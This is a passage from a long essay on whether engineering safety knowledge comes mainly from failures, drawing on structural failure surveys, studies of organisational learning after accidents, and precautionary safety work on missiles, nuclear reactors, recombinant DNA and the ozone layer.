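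A harder problem for this view is that engineers cannot use a published theory until they have some reason to trust it and some way of telling when it applies. Rankine's advice on axles was correct, but in 1843 it competed with a popular theory about crystals, and engineers had no good way to choose between them until Wöhler produced his measurements. The whirl flutter paper was trustworthy enough but did not seem to apply to anything that anyone was building. At Tacoma the engineers had good reason to trust their theory, but it directed their attention away from the danger. Saying that "the knowledge existed" in such cases credits the profession with something that perhaps two or three people had, and that they could not have defended against objections about cost.

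Accidents can lead engineers to trust knowledge they already have. After two Comets had broken up, nobody needed persuading that cabin fatigue deserved a full-scale test. But Wöhler won engineers' trust with machines that broke iron bars in a workshop, and the tank test that burst the Comet's cabin could have done the same before the crashes. In both cases, a test that resembled real use convinced engineers. If trust depends on such tests, a disaster can prompt people to run them, but only after it has done great harm.

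The choice of cases also favours Turner. They are famous partly because an inquiry found a neglected warning, which makes a better story than an accident that surprised everybody. Charles Perrow complained that accident investigations look only at systems that failed and ignore similar ones that did not. Plenty of other organisations had rigid beliefs, scattered information and unread memoranda in 1986 but did not have an accident.

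The bias can also make it seem that less was known before an accident, since people who ignored a warning have reason to hide it. If the IAEA's advisers had stopped at their first report on Chernobyl, the accident would have been blamed on reckless operators, with no mention of the faulty rods or the letter about them.

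## What surveys of failures show

Surveys are a better guide than famous accidents to how often failures teach engineers something new, because they also include ordinary failures, such as a warehouse roof collapsing under snow. The largest surveys cover buildings, and they suggest that few structural failures reveal a danger that engineers had not already described.

### What the builders had overlooked

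In 1976 Matousek and Schneider published a survey of 800 cases of damage to structures, which became the starting point for many later surveys. Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues (2007) report in *Design of Safe Timber Structures*, a review from Lund University in Sweden, that much of the damage was modest. It cost less than 20,000 Swiss francs in about half the cases, and more of it was found during construction than afterwards.

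For 723 of the cases, Matousek and Schneider recorded how the people on the project had dealt with what triggered the damage, such as a load on the structure.

| How the project had treated the danger | Share of 723 cases |
|---|---|
| Did not consider it | 26% |
| Considered it incorrectly | 26% |
| Considered it insufficiently | 16% |
| Considered it and accepted the risk | 22% |
| Unknown | 10% |

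The top three rows add up to 68 per cent. The Lund review puts the share at "almost 75 %", which is roughly right only if one leaves out the unknown cases, since 68 is about 76 per cent of the remaining 90.

In 22 per cent of cases, people knew about the danger and accepted the risk, sensibly or not. In another 42 per cent, they had thought about the danger but got it wrong or did too little. That leaves at most 36 per cent in which nobody on the project may have thought of the danger, and even then an engineer elsewhere may have known about it.

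A false theory could also have contributed to some of the failures in the "incorrectly" row. Moisseiff considered wind at Tacoma Narrows and de Havilland considered fatigue in the Comet, and in both cases their whole profession shared part of the mistake. The survey therefore cannot show how many of its failures were epistemic accidents in Downer's sense.

The Lund review also reports a survey by Walker, who sorted failures by whether larger safety factors in the design could have prevented them. Walker judged that larger factors could not have prevented 90 per cent of the failures, and classed these as gross human errors. The most common cause, at 36 per cent, was a poor understanding of the loads or of how the structure would behave. None of the failures came from an unlucky combination of loads, which is one of the things safety factors are meant to cover.

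The figure of 90 per cent includes 7 per cent for unforeseeable misuse, sabotage, natural catastrophes and deterioration, which are hardly errors by the builders, and 5 per cent for "others". Extra strength can protect a structure from gross errors, as it did when a supplier put bad wire into the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge.

Later work also attributes failures more to people than to materials. Ren (2024), in *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety*, cites many studies that found that human error, not technical deficiency, was the main cause of structural failures. *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* draws a similar conclusion from databases of rocket failures, so the pattern is not limited to old trades like building.

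But "human error" can be defined so broadly that it covers almost any failure. Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, in *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases* (2014), quote a general definition from the psychologist James Reason, which covers every occasion when a planned sequence of activities fails to achieve its intended outcome. By that definition the Comet crashes were human error, and so is every epistemic accident. The engineer Dov Kaminetzky, who also thought that all failures were human errors, divided them more usefully into ignorance, carelessness and greed. Only ignorance is relevant to whether a failure revealed anything new, and a survey would still have to separate what the designer didn't know from what nobody knew.

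Duckenfield's thesis on Irish failures describes 32 cases, drawn from his more than 40 years as a structural engineer and sometimes expert witness, and from interviews with other senior engineers. None of the failures was of a new type, and contemporary structural theory could explain them all. Contractors caused about 60 per cent and designers about 40 per cent, but the three failures with the most serious potential consequences all resulted from design errors. These involved a curved bridge, a precast staircase in a school, and a building on concrete piles in chemically contaminated ground.

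Duckenfield chose the 32 failures from a longer list, partly because they held interesting lessons. That should have favoured novel failures if he had come across any. But the sample is small. By the rule of three, finding no novel failures even in a random sample of 32 would be compatible with a true rate of about 9 per cent.

The Dutch Safety Board reached a similar view of the Dutch construction industry after the roof of an extension to FC Twente's football stadium collapsed during construction in 2011, killing two people and injuring nine. Workers had started the finishing structure and loaded the roof before the main steelwork was complete and stable. According to Terwel and colleagues, the board doubted that the industry was learning from its failures, because the causes of the collapse repeated those of earlier failures.

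### What the percentages leave out

Nobody has a random sample of failures. According to the Lund review, many surveys depend on volunteered cases. Matousek and Schneider got their cases from insurance companies. Insurers need to know how much the damage cost and who should pay, and have little reason to search the scientific literature for an earlier description of the failure mechanism.

The source of the cases can greatly change how often a survey traces failures to design. Terwel and colleagues compared 741 Dutch cases: 401 from a building-trade newspaper, 151 from arbitration awards, and 189 from a confidential scheme for reporting mistakes. The main cause lay in the design phase in 15 per cent of the newspaper cases, 26 per cent of the arbitration cases and 61 per cent of the confidential reports. Most of the confidential reports came from building control officers and structural engineers,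 who often caught mistakes while they were still on paper. Someone who relied on the newspaper alone might send more inspectors to building sites when the confidential reports would suggest hiring more people to check drawings.

Some kinds of structure hardly appear in the records. A survey of about 600 failures from an American engineering magazine found that 86 per cent involved reinforced concrete and only 3 per cent timber. The Lund review suggests this is partly because many American timber buildings have no engineer, so their failures don't appear in the engineering news.

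The surveys also cover a mature field. People have been putting up ordinary buildings for thousands of years, and Duckenfield notes that Irish structures tend to be smaller and less innovative than those abroad. A survey of steamboat boilers in 1825 would have listed many explosions that nobody could explain. Even in Elskes's list of iron bridges, about a quarter of the collapses had no recognisable cause beyond a lack of strength. The share of failures that reveal something new probably falls as a technology ages, so a low figure for modern buildings is weak evidence about a ten-year-old technology.

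A more basic problem is that these surveys measure the share of failures that reveal a new danger, not the share of new dangers that engineers discover through failures. Suppose 1,000 structures fail over thirty years and five of the failures each reveal a different new danger. A survey would find that 99.5 per cent of the failures revealed nothing new. But if engineers learned of only six new dangers in that time, they discovered five of the six through failures. The survey figures therefore don't contradict Petroski's account of where knowledge comes from.

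The surveys also count each failure once, however much engineers learned from it. Tacoma Narrows would have been one case in 800, with the same weight as a cracked floor, although it changed how engineers design every long suspension bridge. A better measure would count the later structures that each lesson protected, but no survey of this kind does so.

The surveys do support checking as a practical way to prevent failures. Matousek and Schneider thought effective checking could have prevented many of the failures they studied, and that seems right even if we discount their percentages heavily. A second engineer with ordinary knowledge can catch an ordinary mistake. In 2003 four roof trusses fell in a Finnish exhibition hall two weeks after it opened. The failure began at a joint where the manufacturer had fitted only 7 of the 33 steel dowels, which anyone could have noticed by counting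 them.

### Whether organisations learn more from failure than from success

Management researchers have asked whether an organisation that has failed becomes less likely to fail again. In the best-known of these studies, published in 2010, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai examined orbital rocket launches because the industry is young, failures are fairly common, and it is usually obvious whether a launch has worked.

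*Making the Most of Failure*, published by strategy+business, describes a study of more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. The researchers used regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to see how an organisation's past failures and successes affected its chance of failing next time. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, while past successes had much less effect. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that the researchers found little significant learning from success, though they thought it might occur in other settings.

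Madsen and Desai also estimated how quickly organisations lost what they had learned. After one year, they kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. If these rates stayed constant, about 56 per cent of the knowledge from a failure would remain after five years, and less than 1 per cent of the knowledge from a success. Madsen and Desai also found that the size of a failure influenced how much an organisation learned from it.

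They illustrate the difference with the space shuttle. In 2002 a piece of foam insulation broke off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated very little. The next year foam struck Columbia, the shuttle broke up, and seven astronauts died. A commission then reviewed 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. This is good evidence that failures make organisations pay attention, but weaker evidence that they reveal new dangers, since NASA already knew that foam could come off and hit the vehicle.

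The statistics may exaggerate the effect. In 2017 Victor Bennett and Jason Snyder argued in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* that a common method in this field can find learning where there is none. The method predicts an organisation's next result from its numbers of past successes and failures. Suppose a rocket succeeds three times, fails, and then succeeds again. The failed launch and the one after it both come after three successes, but the later one also comes after a failure. A regression that holds the number of successes constant therefore compares these two launches and attributes the later success to the failure. Something similar happens after every isolated failure, even if the results are pure chance.

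To test this, Bennett and Snyder simulated series of 1,000 results, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure whatever had happened before. The usual statistical test should wrongly find an effect in about 5 per cent of such series, but it found one in roughly half. They then applied the method to records of more than 41,000 American liver transplants. Hospitals seemed to learn a lot from patients who died within a day of surgery, but the apparent effect was only about half as large as the one in data with random deaths.

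Bennett and Snyder suggested looking at the next few operations instead of the whole history. In a larger set of about 111,000 transplants, a death within a day did not make the next patient at the same hospital safer. The next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher, though this estimate is imprecise. The average risk was just over 1 per cent.

This test could easily miss slow learning, because a hospital may need months to change a procedure. A patient can also die after a transplant without anyone making a mistake. Bennett and Snyder list the launch study among those that used a similar method, but say their own results do not necessarily refute it, because the earlier studies all varied the method in some way. Madsen and Desai may well be right that organisations learn more from failures than from successes, but their figures of 89 and 34 per cent look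 more exact than the method allows.

### Airlines, railways and coal mines

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) studied American airlines from 1983 to 1997. On average, an airline had about four accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. An incident is an event that affected or could have affected safety without doing serious harm. Airlines with more past events had slightly lower rates later. The study estimated that five more past events went with about 0.2 fewer per 100,000 departures, or 5 per cent of the average.

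The variety of causes seemed to matter more than the number of events. Airlines whose past events were one standard deviation more varied in cause had about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures. One executive described two accidents at the same airline within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and in the other, mechanics forgot to replace engine covers and the oil drained out in flight. The two had nothing obvious in common, so the airline looked deeper and found that both the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying to keep flights on time.

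Airlines with more accidents naturally have more varied ones, so the two effects are hard to separate. Bennett and Snyder list this study too among those with a method like the one they criticise. Even so, the study found that airlines with more varied experience later had fewer errors by pilots, ground crews, flight attendants and mechanics, but not fewer equipment faults. This makes sense if airlines mostly learn how to operate aircraft, while manufacturers learn how to design them. Having more events with a particular cause generally did not protect an airline from that cause in future, except in the case of accidents with only one cause.

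Railway companies seem to learn partly from each other. Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, examined the accident costs of large American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. When a railway's accident rate was close to its target, the railway learned mostly from its own experience. When the rate was well above or below the target, the railway learned less from its own accidents and more from those of other companies.

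Madsen's *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009), a study of fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006, shows most clearly how quickly organisations forget. According to a news release from BYU, his university, the data covered 938 fatal accidents and 20,864 mines. After a fatal accident, the chance of another at the same mine was about 85 per cent lower for two years. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident reduced the risk of a fatal one by 7 per cent for a year.

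The figure of 85 per cent probably rests on few events. Madsen says that a given mine has a fatal accident about once in 250 years. At that average rate, the two-year periods following 938 accidents would together include only seven or eight more fatal accidents, and a fall of 85 per cent would leave about one. The true numbers are probably higher, since some mines are larger or more dangerous than others, but a few more or fewer accidents could still change the estimate considerably.

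A fatal accident also lowered the risk at other American mines by 2.5 to 3 per cent. Though small, this effect may prevent more accidents in total than the effect at the mine itself. If 1,000 mines of equal risk are operating, a 2.5 per cent fall at each prevents as many accidents as making 25 of them perfectly safe.

Madsen could not tell from his data why mines became safer. He thinks a death reminds miners how dangerous the work is, so they pay more attention to the safety procedures they already have. He also points out that 37 per cent of the industry's workers leave their jobs each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of the people who were at a mine during an accident would still be there five years later.

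If this explanation is right, the accidents mostly led people to apply safety knowledge they already had. The speed of forgetting supports it, because fear and vigilance might vanish from a mine in five years, but a new design rule or a new understanding of how gas explodes normally would not. An organisation's learning is therefore poor evidence that its profession discovered anything. An airline that finally trains its crews properly has learned something, and its accident rate may fall, but it has not added to the profession's knowledge. Conversely, an accident may reveal a mechanism that every manufacturer then designs against, while the company that suffered it goes bankrupt and learns nothing.

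*Take Your Time?* (Desai and Madsen, 2022), a later study of the whole history of satellite launches up to 2017, found that organisations generally learned more when they launched in quick succession. But they did better with a slower pace after a recent failure, or when the work was new or complex. Fly-fix-fly therefore seems to depend on leaving enough time between launches to fix problems.

Despite this, old kinds of accident have recurred. After more than a decade of work on methods for analysing accidents, Carroll and Fahlbruch (2011) judged that the field's promises "were only partly kept". Industries still faced both new kinds of events and repeats of old ones. For example, the causes of the loss of Columbia resembled those of the Challenger disaster 17 years earlier.

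### Counting where safety rules came from

A count of safety rules by origin would address the question more directly than a survey of failures. It would show how many of the rules engineers now follow began with an accident, how many with reports of faults in service, and how many with a calculation or a test. Nobody appears to have published such a count for any major industry.

For aviation, there are only general descriptions of what shaped safety standards. The US National Academies listed influences on American aircraft standards since 1927, including public concern about safety, new technology, and lessons from accidents and incidents, but did not say how much each had contributed. They also said that changes to certification standards typically come from the process of keeping existing aircraft airworthy. That process deals with harmless faults as well as crashes, so the statement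 does not show how often accidents led to the changes.

The nearest thing to a count comes from nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* sorts 876 safety issues into seven groups, some of them named after accidents. The Chernobyl group contains 32 issues, and another group consists of items from the plan that followed Three Mile Island, the worst US nuclear power accident. But *Section 2. Task Action Plan Items* contains 142 issues, and all but eight come from two lists that NRC staff drew up in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island.

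Many of these issues, though, never became rules. The NRC concluded that Chernobyl called for no immediate changes to its regulations, so the 32 Chernobyl issues do not represent 32 new rules. The 27 issues in the human factors group, which concern how people operate a plant, belong to a programme meant to complete work from the Three Mile Island plan, although the group's name suggests that they came from research.

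Researchers could make a proper count by taking a random sample of rules from one code, such as the boiler code or the American standards for airliners. With a sample of 400 rules, the margin of error for any share would be at most about five percentage points. For each rule, they would trace when someone first described the danger, when someone first proposed the remedy, and what led the authorities to adopt it. The NRC's *Tables* include a list that could serve as a partial model. It matches reports on operating experience to the safety issues they raised or supported.

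A count of safety rules should record what prompted each rule separately from where its remedy came from. The Armagh accident led to the law that made British railways fit automatic brakes, but Westinghouse had developed the brake 17 years earlier. A count that recorded only the trigger or only the remedy would attribute the rule entirely to the accident or entirely to the invention. Two researchers should classify each rule independently, with a category for rules that have no traceable origin, such as the oldest safety margins.

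Official records would probably overstate the role of accidents. A committee that wants to impose an expensive rule has a reason to cite a recent disaster, even if its members have argued for the rule for ten years. Researchers would therefore have to look for earlier drafts of the rule, including any the committee rejected.

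## Technologies made safer before any disaster

Engineers can write safety rules before any accident happens. In the 1940s and 1950s, the builders of nuclear missiles and reactors felt they could not wait for an accident, because the first serious failure might destroy a city. They tried to work out by calculation and testing how their machines could fail. Molecular biologists later tried the same approach with genetic engineering, and atmospheric chemists with the ozone layer. It is often hard to tell whether their foresight prevented a disaster or the danger was small all along.

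### System safety

The US military had long made aircraft safer by "fly-fix-fly", which meant flying them, fixing whatever went wrong, and flying them again. *The History of System Safety*, a textbook chapter, says this worked best with aircraft that flew low and slowly, and did not suit systems that had to be "first-time safe". Even with aircraft, the losses were heavy. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, reports that the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, or about ten a week, and that 8,547 people died. The air force blamed most of these accidents on pilots.

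Intercontinental ballistic missiles had no pilots, so accidents could not be blamed on them. On the first American ones, Atlas and Titan, each engineer looked after the safety of his own part, and nobody was responsible for how the parts worked together. One silo had a lift that raised a fuelled missile to the surface for firing. The designers had chosen its counterweights for raising the missile and had not considered that after a drill the crew would have to lower it, still full of fuel. On the first attempt to do so, the drive held until the last five feet, when the missile dropped and exploded, widening the silo from 40 feet across to about 100.

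In system safety, the discipline that grew out of these programmes, engineers first list hazards, the conditions that could lead to a serious loss, such as a fuelled missile hanging in a silo. They then work backwards to what could cause each one, including cases in which every part works as its designer intended. A common tool is the fault tree, a diagram that starts with the accident and branches down into its possible causes. In the silo, the missile might fall because the drive and the brake both failed, or because the crew lowered it fully fuelled. If the drive failed once in 1,000 trips and the brake, independently, once in 100, a double failure would cause one fall in 100,000 trips. Lowering a fuelled missile would cause a fall nearly every time, so the engineers would know to fix that first.

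Next they try to design the hazard out. They might fit different counterweights, or install pipes to drain the fuel at the surface. Alarms, guards and written procedures are the last choice, because they leave the hazard in place and depend on something else working. The engineers then check by analysis and testing that each remedy works, and they keep a record of every hazard until someone has dealt with it. Leveson reports that teams make 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related design decisions in the earliest stages of a project, so they need the list of hazards before they start detailed drawings.

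This method of avoiding accidents drew heavily on earlier accidents. The term "system safety" may have first appeared in 1954, in a paper whose title began "Applying Lessons Learned from Accident Investigations". A TU Delft history of safety science links the fault tree both to the air force's fear of launching a missile by mistake and to a 1958 explosion of missiles in New Jersey. Four of the air force's 71 Atlas F missiles then blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. Officers went ahead with one silo test against the safety engineer's advice, despite a dangerous buildup of oxygen, and a fire destroyed the missile. In another accident, a 120-ton door fell and killed five people. Correcting the faults would have cost so much that the air force retired the whole fleet and hurried its successor, Minuteman, into service.

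The air force issued its first system safety specification in 1962, before the Atlas F explosions of 1963 and 1964. Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, calls those explosions one of the signals that the new discipline was needed, but they cannot have started it. Earlier missile failures and the fear of much worse ones must have been enough to do that, though the explosions probably helped to persuade everyone else. The Defense Department required system safety programmes from all its development contractors in 1966. NASA, whose safety staff had mainly protected workers on the ground, adopted the method after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967.

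The founders of system safety most feared an accidental nuclear explosion, but the accidents that prompted the field were much smaller. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out that no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in more than 60 years. They also mention the political scientist Scott Sagan's collection of alarming near misses, which could be read as evidence of either good defences or good luck. The record alone cannot settle which, because by the rule of three, 60 years without a detonation exclude only rates above about one every 20 years.

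System safety also depends on somebody thinking of the hazard. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander although each of its parts worked as specified. The problem was the interaction between the sensors in the landing legs and the software that decided when to shut off the engines. Leveson says the engineers would have changed the software if they had known about it. The same year a Titan rocket left an $800 million military satellite in a useless orbit because of a mistake in preparing the rocket's software. The programme had cut back on system safety, and its risk analysis covered only problems that had occurred on earlier launches. That part of the software had never caused trouble, so the analysts rated it a low risk.

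### Reactors and trials on paper

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, set up a Reactor Safeguards Committee under the physicist Edward Teller. The committee had no reactor disasters to study. Teller later wrote that industry's usual method of trial and error carried intolerable risks with reactors, since one mistake could endanger a whole city. He concluded that "the trials had to be on paper because actual errors could be catastrophic" (*The Legacy of Hiroshima*, 1962, quoted by Devanney).

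Two calculations show what trials on paper could reveal. In a paper for a 1955 conference in Geneva, McCullough, Mills and Teller, in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, worked out how fast a reactor could run out of control. A chain reaction proceeds in generations, as neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. A small share of the neutrons emerge late, which normally keeps the reaction slow. If it ever grows without needing the late ones, its power multiplies by e, or about 2.7, in a time

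T = ℓ / k

where ℓ is the time between generations and k is the fraction by which each generation outnumbers the one before. For a large reactor of the time ℓ was about a thousandth of a second. With k at 0.01, T is a tenth of a second, and the power rises a thousandfold in 0.7 seconds. No operator could react in time, so the shutdown system had to be automatic.

The other calculation concerned the radioactive material that might escape. In a year, a reactor producing 60,000 kilowatts of electricity would create about 100 kilograms of radioactive waste, which, if spread evenly, could bring a layer of air one kilometre deep and 1,000 kilometres square up to the permitted limit. Even a modest burst could release this material, though the physicists did not expect a reactor to explode like a bomb. *Effect Of "Runaway" Reactors*, a press report from the conference, carried Teller's warning that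 such an accident might empty cities and poison watersheds.

The first remedy was to keep reactors away from people, a practice the committee took over from the wartime bomb project (Morone and Woodhouse, *Averting Catastrophe*, 1988). It wanted an empty zone around each reactor, surrounded by a zone with no more than 10,000 inhabitants. When the AEC planned a fairly large reactor at a laboratory just outside Chicago, the committee objected. According to Idaho National Laboratory, it advised the AEC to build its experimental reactors at a remote location, away from all the existing laboratories. The AEC chose a desert in Idaho.

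Containment began as a way to compensate for an exception to remote siting. General Electric's scientists wanted to build a reactor near their laboratory at Schenectady, New York. The committee feared that sending them to Idaho would disrupt their research, so it agreed "unenthusiastically" to the site. The scientists then proposed to enclose the whole reactor in a gas-tight steel sphere strong enough to survive the worst explosion they could foresee. Designers of submarine reactors couldn't use distance or a heavy sphere, so they relied on preventing accidents, with wide margins and a spare for every vital system.

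By the late 1950s the AEC wanted all three protections in some combination. It asked each licence applicant to work out the "maximum credible accident", such as a sudden break in a main cooling pipe followed by failure of the emergency cooling, and to show that the building would hold the radioactivity. This greatly reduced what engineers had to foresee, because they could miss many of the ways a pipe might break as long as they judged the worst result correctly. But they left out events they considered incredible, such as the steel vessel around the core bursting, and that judgement could also be wrong.

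The field did have accidents. The core of a Canadian research reactor partly melted in 1952, and a small army reactor at the Idaho site exploded in 1961, killing its three operators. The Idaho site was in the desert, too far from the public for anyone outside to be harmed, as the committee had intended. McCullough and colleagues had already attributed the absence of deaths up to 1955 to luck. They wanted operators to be as careful after ten years of safe running as on the first day, unlike the bridge designers in Petroski's histories, who grew less careful over time.

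The safeguards weakened as reactors grew. The largest American reactor of the early 1960s produced 200 megawatts, and by 1966 utilities were ordering reactors six times as powerful. If the core of such a large reactor melted, it might go through the floor of the containment building. Engineers suggested larger buildings and devices to catch the molten core, but could not guarantee that any of them would work. From 1967 the AEC relied mainly on preventing meltdowns. Its engineers now had to think of every way a meltdown could happen, and somebody could always suggest another. An AEC study estimated that reactors due in the early 1970s took about 3.5 hours of labour per kilowatt to build. A later government study projected 13 to 18 hours by the mid-1980s, partly because of added safety features.

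*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, counts civilian nuclear power as a success of built-in precaution. Its best evidence is Three Mile Island, where no radiation deaths are projected. The containment building trapped most of the radioactive material that escaped from the damaged fuel. Engineers in the 1950s had intended containment to do this, although by 1979 regulators no longer considered melted cores when they licensed a plant. Chernobyl, which had no comparable building, contaminated much of Europe. The comparison suggests that containment works but doesn't prove it, because the two reactors failed in such different ways.

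Devanney, who supports nuclear power, thinks Teller overestimated the danger. He calls the idea of intolerable harm a "Lie" and argues that even a major release does far less damage than burning fossil fuels. The law review article's estimates partly support him, with about 4,000 eventual deaths from Chernobyl and 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power stations in 2010 alone. But the Soviet authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people, and Teller was worried about a reactor on the edge of a large city. His committee kept reactors away from such places, so the accident he feared could not happen.

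### Five strategies in five cases

In a book first published in 1986, the political scientists Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse asked why the United States had gone decades without a catastrophe from technologies that could have caused one. They expected to find that regulators had bungled and the country had been lucky. They found that regulators had shown more good sense than that, working out five strategies piecemeal.

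Regulators protected people against the worst outcome by containing it, banning the riskiest uses or limiting the damage. They erred on the side of caution when they did not know how bad a danger was. They tested for dangers in advance where they could, and set priorities for testing because they could not test everything. They also learned from errors, and tightened or relaxed the original precautions as they learned more.

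| Case | What gave the warning | Main precaution by 1986 | Could anyone test the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemicals | harm to bees, crops, wildlife and workers | screening of new chemicals | partly, on animals |
| Nuclear power | calculation | distance, containment, back-up systems | only piece by piece |
| Recombinant DNA | biologists' doubts about a planned experiment | bans and containment | largely |
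| Ozone layer | a theory of atmospheric chemistry | a ban on most aerosol uses | parts of the theory |
| Greenhouse effect | theory and computer models | none beyond research | no |

Morone and Woodhouse had assumed that learning from error would be nearly useless against dangers whose harm could be severe and might take decades to appear, and they were surprised by how much of this learning had happened. Pesticides are their best example. Beekeepers noticed in the 1870s that their bees were dying. Entomologists put a net over a tree with bees inside, sprayed the tree and found most of the bees dead, and by the 1890s advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the blossom was over. In 1925 British newspapers discovered arsenic on American apples. The British government threatened an embargo, and American exporters cleaned up the fruit they sent abroad. Scientists needed about 25 years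 to gather persuasive evidence against DDT, but the United States eventually restricted it, and later pesticides broke down much faster.

This learning worked partly because the chemicals did less harm than anyone had reason to expect. Americans released hundreds of billions of pounds of new chemicals while knowing almost nothing about their effects. If one common chemical had caused cancer in a tenth of the people exposed, after a delay of 20 years, people relying on trial and correction would have discovered the harm far too late. Morone and Woodhouse admit this, and also that some of the harm may not yet have appeared.

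Their claim that there had been no catastrophe is also open to question. They define a severe threat as one that could kill thousands of people a year. Asbestos, which they mention as a hazard that took even longer than DDT to recognise, was probably killing that many in the United States when they wrote. *Warding Off Technological Calamities*, the Los Angeles Times review of the book, instead criticised it for leaving out politics. The reviewer said that how safe is safe enough is a political question that no experiment can answer.

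### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He cancelled the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria infected a laboratory worker and spread. The question remained because techniques for moving genes between species, known as recombinant DNA, were improving quickly.

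In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* asking biologists to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous, and biologists voluntarily did so. In February 1975 participants at an international meeting in Asilomar, California, agreed to continue the pause for the riskiest work and drew up safety guidelines for the rest. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these into formal rules in June 1976.

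The rules banned six kinds of experiment, including any that released altered organisms into the environment, and sorted the rest by how dangerous they might be. The more dangerous ones needed laboratories with air locks, showers and equipment to sterilise the air. Biologists also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would probably do no harm. As with the early reactors, nobody had to predict exactly how an accident would begin.

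With these protections in place, the biologists tested whether their fears were justified. Most experiments used K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. In at least four sets of studies, volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of these bacteria, and all the bacteria died within days. Other researchers checked 64 laboratory workers for two years and never found the strain in the workers' stools. That result alone is modest evidence, since by the rule of three it is compatible with a colonisation rate of nearly 5 per cent. Experts also accepted that antibiotics or starvation might help the bacteria to settle. But an epidemic would have required the bacteria to escape, settle, spread and cause disease, and each step looked unlikely.

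The NIH also paid for an experiment in which scientists tried to create the danger. They put the DNA of a virus into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice in 13 ways. Only one way made any mice ill, and less often than the virus itself would have. Most biologists found this reassuring. A few critics correctly replied that the experiment had revealed a new route of infection, but this did not show that the altered bacteria were worse than the natural virus. The NIH relaxed its rules in 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the spring of 1982 it no longer banned any category of experiment outright.

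The pause probably did not prevent a disaster. Biologists have since used the technique on an enormous scale, for example to make insulin for people with diabetes, without causing the epidemics they once feared. But nobody knew that in 1974, and the pause delayed only a small part of the field, by about two years. Some critics thought that biologists had declared the work safe because they were afraid of Congress, where members introduced 16 bills to regulate it in 1977. Morone and Woodhouse doubt that self-interest explains the agreement, because the AEC had likewise both paid for nuclear research and regulated it, yet nuclear experts never stopped arguing. They think the agreement came mainly from biologists' ability to contain their hazard and test it. Biologists could test a disputed risk by infecting more mice in a laboratory, while nuclear experts could not melt down a full-sized reactor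 for every dispute.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, came into use in the 1930s to make refrigerators safer. Refrigerators had contained ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. CFCs were not poisonous, did not burn and reacted with almost nothing. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans for the same reasons.

In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued in *Nature* that this stability was the problem. Since nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone, the form of oxygen that shields the ground from much of the sun's ultraviolet light:

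Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can react with ozone again, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland expected every 1 per cent loss of ozone to raise the number of skin cancers by 2 per cent.

By late 1975, other scientists had confirmed parts of the theory. They had found CFCs in air from the stratosphere, in amounts that fell with height as the theory predicted, and had shown in the laboratory that ultraviolet light released the chlorine. They could not show that the ozone layer was thinning, because ozone levels vary by as much as 25 per cent from day to day. Most experts thought a loss of less than about 5 per cent would be impossible to detect. The American Chemical Society complained that any restriction would rest on "an unverified scientific prediction". The United States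 nevertheless banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978. It did not ban them in refrigerators, because manufacturers had no good substitute. Sweden, Canada, Denmark and Norway also banned CFC aerosols, but most countries did not.

The danger then appeared to shrink. In 1979 a panel of the National Research Council predicted that continued use of CFCs at current rates would eventually destroy about 16.5 per cent of the world's ozone. By 1983 its estimate was 2 to 4 per cent. The models behind the lower figure included about 200 chemical reactions, roughly twice as many as in 1974, which seemed a good reason to trust them more.

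In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station at Halley Bay was about a third lower in spring than it had been before the mid-1970s. No model had predicted anything like it. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had marked them as probable errors. Over the next two years researchers found that the models had omitted reactions on the surfaces of icy cloud particles. During the dark polar winter, these reactions convert chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that destroy ozone quickly when the sun returns.

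The chemists had therefore identified the right substance but were wrong about where, how fast and by what route it would do the damage. The thinning over Antarctica was a surprise of the kind Downer describes, and scientists discovered it by measuring harm that had already begun. The 1974 theory was still very valuable, because chemists already suspected chlorine, governments had signed a treaty on joint research, and American manufacturers had taken CFCs out of most spray cans. In September 1987, only 28 months after the British report, countries agreed in Montreal to cut production. Without the theory, they would first have had to find out what was causing the thinning.

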